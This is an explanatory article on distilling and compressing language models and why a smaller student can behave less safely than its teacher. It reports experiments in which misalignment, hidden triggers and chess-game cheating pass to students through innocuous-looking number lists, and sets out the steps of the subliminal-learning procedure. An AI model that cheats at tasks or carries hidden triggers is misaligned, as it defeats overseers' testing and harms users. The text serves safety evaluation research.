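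Fine-tuning can bring out more ability than prompting can. Testing with fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain them. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the worst case by training gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges.

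Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed-weight model that OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

OpenAI's model card for the gpt-oss release describes adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b, so the safety case for gpt-oss-20b rested mainly on the larger model being more dangerous. That was reasonable, since a larger model given the same training will usually end up more capable, but it assumes that the smaller model doesn't gain much more from the training. If a small model starts 8 points behind and gains 10 points more than the larger one, it finishes 2 points ahead. More people can also afford to fine-tune the smaller model, because it needs less hardware.

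Google has since shown with 3.5 Flash Cyber how much a small model can gain from this kind of training. In a test that Google's Big Sleep team built around serious flaws in complex software such as Chrome and Safari, the specialised model clearly outperformed both ordinary 3.5 Flash and the newer 3.6 Flash. Most attackers lack Google's security data and expertise, so they might gain less. Still, a developer that releases a small model's weights should try fine-tuning it in the areas of greatest concern. This costs less than fine-tuning the flagship, so expense is a weak reason to skip it.

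## Why matching a teacher's outputs does not fix a student's behaviour

Comparing scores can show that a smaller model is less capable than its flagship, but not that it is as honest or as careful. Distillation does not guarantee this either. A student trained to reproduce the outputs of a well-behaved teacher often behaves well too, but it can do well on the training objective and still act differently from the teacher in the situations that matter most for safety. There are four reasons: the objective is an average, it covers only the inputs in the training set, a small student may be unable to copy what the teacher does, and later training can change either model.

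### Rare situations barely count

Distillation minimises the average KL divergence between teacher and student, so each situation counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the training data. Suppose one training input in 100,000 gives the model a chance to delete a user's backups to free up disk space. The teacher does it with probability 0.001 and the student with probability 0.5. If deleting and not deleting are the only outcomes, the divergence in that situation is

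$$0.001\,\ln\frac{0.001}{0.5} + 0.999\,\ln\frac{0.999}{0.5} \approx 0.69$$

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. Dividing by 100,000 gives the situation's contribution to the average loss, about 0.000007 nats.

Ordinary imperfections in a copied model add far more divergence than the backup problem does. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how far compressed copies of open models diverged from the originals. When simple rounding cut each weight to 4 bits, the median divergence was 0.108 nats, more than 15,000 times the backup problem's contribution. Yet if the backup situation were as common in use as in training, the teacher would delete the backups about once in a hundred million conversations, and the student about 500 times.

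The same reasoning gives a general limit. No situation can contribute less than zero to the loss, so if the average loss is $\bar{L}$ and a situation makes up a fraction $f$ of the training inputs, the divergence there is at most $\bar{L}/f$. With an average loss of 0.001 nats, which would be a very close copy, and a situation that occurs once in 100,000 inputs, the limit is 100 nats. A student that deleted the backups 99.9% of the time would have a divergence of only 6.9. A low loss therefore cannot certify rare behaviour. (It isn't evidence of bad behaviour either, since the student may have learned from similar, more common situations to leave people's files alone.)

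Average divergence is a rough guide even to common behaviour. Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with their originals and counted how often the most likely next token changed. The results imply that at an average divergence of 0.01 nats, this token can change at about 1.3% to 5.7% of positions, depending on the model and the text. One cause is that a minority of positions can account for most of the divergence. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that, on maths problems, 20% of positions accounted for 94% of the loss between a teacher and a student that had not yet learned from it.

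### Inputs outside the training set

The training objective doesn't directly constrain how the student responds to inputs it never sees in training. Two students could match the teacher perfectly on every training input and still respond differently to an attacker's disguised request, or to a prompt in a language missing from the data. Their responses to such inputs depend on how each student generalises. Generalisation can work very well, as it did when Hinton and colleagues' student recognised the digit 3 without training on any 3s, but the teacher's probabilities for other digits had given that student hints about 3s. If the ordinary training data contains no such hints about a dangerous situation, the student has much less information to generalise from.

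Language models also produce some of their own unfamiliar inputs. A student trained on the teacher's text learns to continue passages the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. *EasyOPD* (2026) explains that one departure from what the teacher would write can lead the student to text unlike its training data, and that errors can then compound. If a student made such a departure at 1% of tokens, independently each time, only about 13% of its 200-token answers would contain none. Most departures would be harmless changes of wording, but an agent that takes one odd step early in a long job may spend the rest of it in situations the teacher never demonstrated.

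### What a small student can copy

Suppose a teacher can tell disguised requests for a dangerous recipe from harmless questions that look much the same. It refuses 99% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones. The student is too small to detect the difference, so it has to treat both kinds alike. If 99 in 100 of these requests are harmless, the refusal rate that minimises the student's loss is the teacher's average rate:

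$$0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 0.02$$

The best possible copy would refuse about 2% of the dangerous requests, and more training on the same data wouldn't help.

*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) measured this effect in physics classifiers. Distillation reduced the divergence between student and teacher in all 30 pairs of the main comparison, by more than half on average. But a transformer with only 1,000 parameters diverged from its teacher as much as the same network trained without distillation.

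Language models show a less extreme version, known as the capacity gap. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Beyond a certain point, a better teacher produced a worse student. The divergence between the two models rose with the teacher's capability in every case. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had proposed that a student's size determines the best size for its teacher, but Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size mattered only because it affects how well the teacher predicts text. They describe the gap as a difference in learning capacity, which includes both what the student can represent and how well training can find a good solution.

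If a developer improves its flagship but keeps its small model the same size, the small model will tend to copy the new flagship less closely than it copied the old one. This makes it harder to rely on the flagship's results when judging the small model.

### Training after distillation

Developers usually train a student further after distillation, and one stage of training can overwrite another. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, researchers took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had made better at maths and distilled it toward its own earlier version. The model lost almost exactly what it had gained. Distilling it toward a 7-billion-parameter teacher also returned it to that earlier level, even though the teacher scored slightly higher than the student.

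The experiment tested maths, but distillation works the same way on refusals as on any other text. Distilling a teacher into a student that has already had safety training could therefore undo some of that training, unless the teacher has had similar training.

The teacher can also change after distillation. If a developer distils a student from an early version of its flagship and then gives the flagship more safety training, the released flagship is no longer the model that the student copied. Its safety evaluations may measure behaviour that the student was not trained on.

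### How often students disagree with their teachers

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave the student the same architecture as its teacher, so a difference in capacity couldn't explain any disagreement between them. They began with an easy case, a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With enough examples, the student gave the same answer as its teacher on more than 99% of test images.

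The next experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The student and teacher agreed on only about 77% of test images, although the student could have matched the teacher perfectly by learning the same weights. On the training images, they agreed 79% of the time after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000.

The main obstacle to matching the teacher was finding the right weights. When the student started from a blend of random weights and the teacher's finished weights, it reached nearly 100% agreement on the training images once the teacher's share was 37.5%. At 25% or less, it settled on a different and worse solution. In a separate experiment with a teacher made of five networks, the best training data raised test agreement to 86%. But students of a completely different teacher often agreed with this one nearly as well, which means that much of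 the agreement came from both models being right.

These were small image classifiers, and their percentages don't carry over to language models, but the pattern has held up. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested students with the same architecture as their teachers on datasets of different sizes, and agreement between student and teacher was always below 100%.

In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) studied language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 19 tasks. Distillation raised the smallest Qwen model's maths performance by 10.4%, but the best-performing students were not the ones that agreed most with their teachers. The correlation between accuracy and agreement was negative on all six maths tests, but clearly negative on only two. Similarity between the student's written reasoning and the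 teacher's predicted accuracy no better, with correlations between −0.25 and 0.01. Ramesh and colleagues measured that similarity by overlap in wording, a crude method, but a second measure based on meaning gave almost the same ranking.

A student can therefore score well without working the way its teacher does. OpenAI reported tests of whether a monitor can spot misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning, but only for Sol. A distilled model might reason differently from Sol even if it gives the same answers, so those results might not apply to it.

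### Changes that average scores hide

Compression should preserve a model's behaviour more easily than distillation does. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, and pruning removes some of the weights. Both start from the original model's own weights, and Stanton and colleagues found that close copying is possible from that starting point. If even these compressed models behave differently from the original, there is at least as much reason to suspect that a separately trained student does too.

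*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six ways of quantizing language models. Up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, but the switches mostly cancelled out, so accuracy moved by no more than 2 points. Models are less certain of their wrong answers, so compression changes those more often, and some of the changes land on the right option. In one 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with only 5.0% of the right ones.

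Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found the same thing in 1,707 published comparisons. In 145 of them the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, yet in 128 of those it got different questions right. Singh also audited 16 public claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated in advance how large a difference would count as equivalent. Singh gives the number of test items a developer needs to support such a claim:

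$$n \approx \frac{6.2\,d}{m^2}$$

Here $d$ is the share of items on which one model is right and the other wrong, and $m$ is the largest acceptable difference in average score. The formula gives the number of items needed for an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when the true averages are identical. If a flagship and its sibling differ on 10% of refusal prompts, the developer would need about 6,200 prompts to show that their overall refusal rates are within 1 point, and this would show only that the averages are close.

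Changes that cancel out in the average can hide harm to particular groups. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared 50 quantized models with their originals. Even where the average bias score showed no significant change, 13% to 14% of responses changed on two multiple-choice tests and 21% on a test of open-ended conversation. One model gave 18.6% more biased responses about men after quantization, and another gave 14.1% fewer about short people. The multiple-choice figures are more reliable, because the automated judge that labelled the open-ended replies overcounted changes on some datasets.

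Other results are more reassuring. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that quantization generally does not amplify stereotypes across subgroups, though its effects vary unpredictably between models. *QuantiBias* (2026) found that refusals survived quantization, but that standard tests missed stereotypes the models produced unprompted in longer writing. So compression doesn't reliably make models worse, but a stable average score is weak evidence that a model's behaviour has stayed the same.

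Compression seems to reduce accuracy most on rare cases. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) removed half the weights from an image classifier. Its average accuracy fell only from 76.68% to 75.87%, but accuracy on 170 of the 1,000 categories changed by significantly more or less than the average. (About 50 would do so by chance at the significance level used, so the real number is probably nearer 120.) The losses were concentrated in a small set of categories, and the images most affected were unusual or hard to classify.

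Distillation can do similar damage. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, found that distillation raised image classifiers' overall accuracy but could lower accuracy on categories with few examples. The students had copied and amplified the teacher's errors. Giving the teacher less influence where it was unreliable largely fixed the problem, but developers must first identify those cases.

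### What better distillation can repair

Some of these failures come from poor training methods. Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) argue in *Knowledge distillation* that distillation, done correctly, can shrink large vision models without hurting their performance, but their evidence is about accuracy. Stanton and colleagues tried many of the same measures, including training for longer and showing the teacher and student identical images. The student's accuracy improved, but its predictions still differed widely from the teacher's.

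Broader data gives the student more situations in which to match the teacher. On-policy distillation also helps the student in situations its own mistakes create, because the teacher gives feedback on the wrong tokens in text the student generates, as *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) explains. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that the overlap between the two models' most likely tokens rose from 72% to 91% in successful runs.

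The same researchers found that the teacher's feedback became less reliable later in long responses, which is a problem for agents that work for hours. *Exploring and Enhancing the Transfer of Distribution in Knowledge Distillation* (2024) found that training on the student's own text can make the results worse if the student still performs poorly.

On-policy training doesn't by itself cover rare situations either, because the developer still chooses the prompts. In the backup example, the reverse KL divergence that many on-policy methods use is 2.76 nats instead of 0.69, but it still adds only about 0.00003 to the average. Adding such situations to the training data works better. If they made up one input in 100, even the ordinary divergence would add 0.007, a thousand times as much as before. This helps with dangers the developer has thought of, but it can't give a small student more capacity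 or stop later training from changing its behaviour. Where the teacher misbehaves, a closer copy will misbehave too.

The developer therefore still has to measure rare behaviour in the finished student, which is difficult with ordinary sampling. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that even OpenAI's deployment simulations become imprecise when events are rare enough. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a more efficient method. The researchers alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collect its answers to a prompt, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version.

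Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives one once in ten. A thousand samples from the original would probably contain no harmful answers, while a thousand from the unsafe version would contain about 100. Counting each of those as one thousandth of an answer gives a total of 0.1 per thousand samples, which matches the original's rate of one in 10,000. This estimate applies only to that model and prompt, so a developer that has tested the teacher must run the test again on the student.

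## Experiments on what students inherit from their teachers

Distillation can give a student traits that nobody can find in its training data, and it can fail to pass on some of the teacher's abilities. Researchers have shown both in experiments where they chose or built the teacher, so they knew what the student could inherit.

### A love of cats, passed on in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the strangest of these effects in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. A student picks up a trait from its teacher through data that has no apparent connection with the trait. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the standard experiment, which works like this:

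1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt saying that it loves a certain animal, such as cats.
2. They ask it to continue a short list of numbers with up to ten more, each of at most three digits.
3. They throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They take a fresh copy of the same model, without the system prompt, and train it on the remaining lists.
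5. They ask this student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings and count how often it names the teacher's.

After the filtering in step 3, a reader would find only numbers in the data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud's group also searched the data with other language models, and that none of their methods could identify the trait.

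The numbers might still carry some faint meaning. For example, a cat-loving model could write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise should blur such associations and weaken the effect, but the effect became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. They concluded that much of the signal comes from accidental quirks in the weights that teacher and student share.

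How much a student inherits depends heavily on how researchers train it. Feng and colleagues trained two students on the same 25,800 lists from a teacher that favored cats. For the first, they used a very small version of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a compact add-on. That student named cats 87% of the time. For the second, they trained all the weights, and it named cats only 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full training also passed on the preference strongly.

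This answers part of an earlier objection. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had found that the effect disappeared under full training and was strongest with medium-sized add-ons, but they used the same learning rate for every size. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each size, the smallest add-ons passed on the trait most strongly.

But Nief and colleagues also found that the effect was fragile. One student named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. A developer who tested that student without a system prompt would have missed most of what it had inherited.

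### Harmful behaviour, triggers and skills

Cloud's group found that misalignment can pass in the same way, through numbers, computer code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied this more closely in open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They made each teacher by training a well-behaved model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad financial advice. Each student started as a copy of that well-behaved model and learned from the teacher on harmless prompts.

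The students became misaligned under all three training methods the researchers tried: training on the teacher's text, matching the teacher's full probabilities on that text, and on-policy distillation. On-policy distillation passed on about as much misalignment as matching the full probabilities, and more than training on the text alone. An on-policy student never trains on text its teacher wrote, so a developer can't make on-policy distillation safe by checking the teacher's text.

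The choice of prompts affected how much misalignment the students inherited. The teacher determined where that misalignment appeared, and it was strongest in the kind of task the researchers had used to corrupt the teacher. If a flagship misbehaves when giving advice, for example, advice is a sensible place to begin testing a student that shares its starting weights.

More complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student was trained only on lists of numbers, yet it answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. Someone who tested it only with men's names would have missed this behavior.

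In another experiment, the researchers altered a teacher's internal activity so that it always tried to cheat at a chess task that could be won only by hacking the game. Students trained on numbers this teacher generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. When the numbers came from an unaltered teacher or one altered at random, the rate was at most 7.3%, so training on numbers doesn't by itself produce cheating.

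Skills can also pass from teacher to student through unrelated data, though the students always fell short of their teachers. One teacher learned to count letters with 95.2% accuracy and then answered ordinary requests unrelated to spelling. Training on those answers raised the student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. A harder skill, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, passed only when the student also saw the teacher's probabilities. A student trained on the text alone learned the format of the answers but not how to produce correct ones.

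Traits don't always pass from teacher to student. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the system-prompt method produced a meaningful effect in only one of four models. The method failed for a more complicated bias, the belief that AI is superior to humans.

### The theorem about a shared starting point

In all of these experiments, the student starts as a copy of the model the researchers used to make the teacher. Cloud's group explained why this matters by proving that, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive a closely related result in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*.

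Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_T$ the teacher's weights after a little training on some task. The student now trains to match the teacher's output on an input that has nothing to do with that task. Let $J$ be a table of how much each output would change if each weight changed slightly. If the weights have changed only a little, the gap between the two models' outputs is about $J(\theta_T-\theta_0)$. One training step to reduce the square of that gap moves the student's weights by

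$$\Delta\theta_S \approx \eta\, J^{\top}J\,(\theta_T-\theta_0)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Multiplying this movement by the teacher's own change in weights shows whether the two point the same way:

$$(\theta_T-\theta_0)\cdot\Delta\theta_S \approx \eta\,\lVert J(\theta_T-\theta_0)\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so a small enough step never moves the student in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever the input. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small step of ordinary training, the student's step either moves it towards that trait too or leaves it where it was.

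Suppose a model has only two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the teacher's training raised $a$ by 1 tiny unit and $b$ by 2. On an unrelated input, the model's output is $3a-b$, so the teacher's output has risen by 1. To raise its own output, the student increases $a$ by three parts and decreases $b$ by one part. The change in $b$ is in the wrong direction, but the student still moves toward the teacher overall, because $1\times3 + 2\times(-1) = 1$ is positive. Different inputs push the student in different directions, but none pushes it away from the teacher overall.

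Li and colleagues demonstrated the effect with networks that classify handwritten digits. They gave the teacher some extra outputs that played no part in its training. They trained the student only to copy those outputs on random noise, but it still became much better than chance at recognising digits. This happened only when both networks had started from the same weights.

The theorem covers small changes in weights and gives the direction of the student's change but not its size, so it can't predict whether a student will name cats 3% or 87% of the time. It also doesn't cover a student whose starting weights differ from the teacher's. In that case, the gap between the two models' outputs reflects every difference between them, and the teacher's trait may be a tiny part of it. A smaller model from the same family has a different number of weights, so $\theta_T-\theta_0$ can't be calculated.

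### Where the signal is

Schrodi and colleagues found that most of the effect comes from a small share of the tokens, called "divergence tokens", where teachers with different biases would choose different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that, in their test, training on these tokens alone preserved the effect, while leaving them out weakened it. The paper's own measurements show that in lists from an owl-loving teacher, the five most telling tokens accounted for about 67% of the difference that the bias made to a list's probability.

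A developer could therefore try deleting those tokens before training. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that this worked better than other kinds of filtering for most animals and models. But finding the tokens requires comparing the teacher with versions of it that have other biases. A developer who doesn't know which flaw to look for can't easily build those versions.

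Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that a system prompt such as "You love cats" shifts a model's internal activity in roughly one direction. Training a student on numbers generated by a teacher with that prompt shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. Removing that shift from the student eliminated more than half of the inherited behaviour.

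This also helps explain why the effect depends on the model. A direction that represents "cats" in one model also changes which numbers that model tends to choose, but the same change in numbers has no connection to cats in another model. When the researchers shifted an OLMo model along its own directions for various traits, it became worse at predicting numbers generated by a Qwen model with the same traits.

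### Students with a different size or starting point

Most small commercial models differ in size from their flagship, so the most important thing to test is whether traits transfer between models that don't share starting weights. In an early test by Cloud's group, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues later found a few cases of modest transfer between different models.

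*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this systematically with Pythia, a family of small open models. Some Pythia models started from the same random weights but were trained on the data in a different order, while others differed in both. The researchers trained students on numbers generated by teachers that preferred a particular animal, and compared them with control students, whose teachers had no such preference. The table shows how many students preferred the animal more than every control did, and the median gain in probability among those students.

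| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models was rarer and much weaker, but it happened more often than expected by chance. One student gained 44.8 points from a teacher of a different size.

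Sharing a base model with the teacher mattered less when students learned from soft targets. Tang and colleagues also used on-policy distillation, with teachers that had learned to prefer bears. Students picked up the preference in 26 of 30 pairings where the teacher was built on a different base model, including some where the two models differed greatly in size. In 13 of the 30, the student picked up the preference more strongly than it did from a teacher built on its own base model.

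Some of this transfer was visible in the teacher's token probabilities. A teacher that prefers bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability even in text that never mentions bears, and the student sees this in the soft targets. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter one once the researchers removed animal names from the training objective. Google also describes keeping probabilities for a limited number of tokens in its distillation for Gemini 2.5, so this route could exist in commercial models too.

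A preference can also pass between different models through ordinary prose. In a method called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday requests, and a language model given the target preference removes every answer that seems to hint at it. Feng and colleagues report that the preference can still pass to a different model, and that follow-up work traced this to faint hints the filter missed.

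A sibling with its own size and starting weights is therefore less likely to inherit a hidden trait than a copy of the flagship, but the risk isn't zero. The risk is probably higher if the developer trained the sibling on soft targets rather than only on text. Starting the sibling from the flagship's weights, for example by pruning them, would bring it closer to the conditions in which hidden traits transfer most easily.

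The size of the risk is also uncertain because Tang and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and colours, mostly in very small models. In the Pythia models, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary language. Askin and colleagues tested harmful behaviour in larger models, but only when teacher and student shared the same starting weights. Testing whether a large model's tendency to deceive passes to a smaller model with its own starting weights would be much closer to commercial distillation.

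### Abilities the student leaves behind

A student can also be safer than its teacher, because it learns what the teacher does and not everything the teacher could do. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested this with unlearning, training meant to remove a skill. Unlearning usually suppresses the skill without erasing it, so a little more training can bring it back.

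Researchers started with a small language model trained on English and Korean, and a second model trained only on English. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's outputs. One student started with the bilingual model's weights and the other with random weights. Both matched the English-only model almost perfectly, including on Korean text. When the researchers then trained both students on Korean, the first recovered the language quickly, while the second learned it about as slowly as the English-only model did. The first student had kept a hidden ability in Korean that its outputs didn't show, because it had started from the bilingual model's weights.

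In the more practical experiment, the researchers suppressed a teacher model's Korean by ordinary unlearning, then distilled the teacher into a new model with random weights. The student copied the teacher's English and its apparent ignorance of Korean, but it relearned Korean much more slowly than the teacher did. In some cases it resisted relearning almost as well as a model that had never seen Korean. The same thing happened with arithmetic when the researchers suppressed multiplication and division.

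Developers could use this to make a small model safer. Suppose a flagship knows how to make a dangerous substance but never reveals it. Someone who obtains the flagship's weights could fine-tune it until it does. A student trained only on the flagship's safe outputs never sees the instructions, so an attacker could recover much less from it. Testing the fine-tuned flagship would therefore lead evaluators to overestimate how dangerous the student is.

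That advantage depends on the student having no other source for the knowledge. Lee and colleagues started their students from random weights and trained them only on the teacher's outputs. A commercial sibling may also have been pretrained on web text, from which it could have learned the dangerous material directly. A sibling made by pruning the flagship would keep some of the flagship's weights and might keep the hidden ability too.

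The teacher's suppression also has to be thorough for the student to resist relearning well. In the arithmetic tests, one unlearning method left the teacher with 1.3% accuracy on multiplication and division, while another left it with 6.8%. The second teacher's student was less resistant to relearning than the first's, but more resistant than its own teacher.

Lee and colleagues used an existing model with 2 billion parameters for questions related to biological and cyber weapons. After unlearning, they partly damaged the model's weights and then repaired it by distillation. This made the unlearned skills harder to recover, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average. They suspect they distilled too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the model's original training.

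### DeepSeek-R1's students

DeepSeek has released six models that it distilled from its large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Two are based on Meta's Llama models and four on Alibaba's Qwen models. The teacher and students are all public, so outsiders can compare their safety directly.

In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested the students and the models they were based on with risky questions in Chinese. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports that R1 itself, on the same measures, refused 67.60% of the questions and gave no harmful answers.

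| Student | Refusals before distillation | Refusals after | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 58.96% | 58.96% | 15.77% | 7.13% |
| Qwen 7B | 64.15% | 60.48% | 7.13% | 3.02% |
| Llama 8B | 60.69% | 59.40% | 3.67% | 3.02% |
| Qwen 14B | 63.93% | 59.40% | 0.00% | 1.30% |
| Qwen 32B | 63.71% | 62.85% | 0.00% | 0.86% |
| Llama 70B | 52.48% | 55.08% | 6.91% | 3.46% |

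All six students refused less often than R1 and gave some harmful answers. Judging them by R1's results would have overstated the safety of each one.

It is less clear whether distillation made the students less safe than before. Refusals fell in four of the six models, but harmful answers also fell in four. The test had 463 questions, so the 32B model's increase in harmful answers amounts to four replies, and changes of about a percentage point in refusals could easily be chance. The clearest loss was on questions about discrimination, which all six models refused less often after distillation. On a separate multiple-choice test of recognising risky content, four models got worse and two improved. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smallest models had little safety knowledge to lose and learned some from the distillation data.

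The before-and-after comparison also depends on DeepSeek having started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen, which have had safety training. If it started some students from the plain pretrained versions instead, those students never had the refusals in the "before" column, but the comparison with R1 would still hold.

How safe R1 itself appears also depends on the test. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by the security company Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania in which R1 failed to resist any of 50 harmful prompts. So even a perfect copy of R1 would look safe on the Chinese questions and unsafe on those 50 prompts.

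The students' refusals may also be more brittle than those of other reasoning models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that the 8B Llama student's decision to refuse some requests could depend on the first sentence of its written reasoning. Opening sentences with similar meanings consistently led to opposite decisions. The same pattern appeared in a Qwen student of R1, whereas OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reached its decisions more gradually. A possible cause, according to the paper, is that students copy the look of careful reasoning without all of its function.

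### Distilling refusals

Training a student on harmless tasks can weaken refusals it already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found this across several model families. Distillation made the students more useful, but also made them comply with more harmful requests. The prompt template, the standard wording placed around each request during training, could make the damage worse. The experiments used only low-rank training, so the effect could be larger or smaller under full training.

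Even training a student on its teacher's safe responses can make the student less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports this result from an attempt to make students more resistant to harmful requests in several languages. The paper also cites a concurrent study in which several kinds of distillation compromised safety. In that study, matching the teacher's probabilities did about 50% more damage than training on its text, even though it copies the teacher more closely.

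The teacher's refusal rate may not be a stable target either. While designing an experiment for *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), researchers measured how often a Gemma 3 student and its Gemma 3 teacher refused harmless requests before distillation. With one prompt template, the student refused 10% and the teacher 32%. With another, the student refused 19.5% and the teacher 12%. Copying the teacher would make the student refuse more harmless requests with the first template and fewer with the second.

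Distilling refusals can work when researchers design the training for it. *SafeSteer* (2026) altered a teacher so strongly that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests. The paper reports that the student learned the teacher's safety features without its habit of refusing harmless requests. This is good for the student's users, but anyone who tested only the teacher would have expected the student to be nearly useless.

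### Why hidden traits can pass when refusals don't

| Trait | Shared starting point? | Did the student inherit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Love of cats, through numbers (Feng and colleagues) | Yes | Strongly with a small add-on, barely with full training on the same data |
| Love of an animal, between models of different sizes (Tang and colleagues) | No | Sometimes, usually weakly |
| Misaligned answers (Askin and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, even with on-policy distillation |
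| French after a woman's name (Dubiński and colleagues) | Yes | Partly: 23.5% of such prompts |
| Cheating at chess (Dubiński and colleagues) | Yes | Partly: 58.3% of games |
| Suppressed Korean or arithmetic (Lee and colleagues) | No | It copied the suppression but little of the hidden ability |
| DeepSeek-R1's refusals (Zhang and colleagues) | No | Incompletely: every student refused less than R1 |

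Researchers judge the inheritance of preferences and of refusals by different standards, which partly explains why a love of cats can pass to a student through lists of numbers while refusals written in plain words may not. In subliminal learning, any clear rise above the untrained model counts as inheritance. The chess student cheated in 58.3% of games while its teacher tried to cheat in all of them, and the experiment was a striking success. If a teacher refused every dangerous request and its student refused only 58.3%, a developer would call it a safety failure.

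Starting weights explain more of the difference. R1's students were built from Llama and Qwen models, so they did not share with R1 the quirks that let traits pass most easily through unrelated data. When a teacher and student do share those quirks, good behaviour seems no harder to pass on than bad behaviour. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, an aligned teacher restored good behaviour in students that had become misaligned.

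Refusing well is also a more complicated trait than liking cats. Blank and colleagues found that a preference can come from one constant shift in a model's internal activity. To refuse well, a model has to tell dangerous requests, including disguised ones, from harmless ones. The French experiment shows that a student can learn a simple conditional rule from unrelated data, but the student followed the rule less than a quarter of the time.

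A student without the teacher's starting weights has to learn to refuse mainly from examples, and a data set built to teach reasoning may contain few refusals. Training on thousands of helpful answers can also weaken the student's existing tendency to refuse. Zhang and colleagues' attempt to repair the R1 models fits this explanation. They trained R1 and its six students on about 50,000 examples that combined safety instructions with reasoning. Refusals of risky questions rose by about 18 percentage points overall, with no significant loss of reasoning ability.

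## How small and large members of released families differ in behaviour

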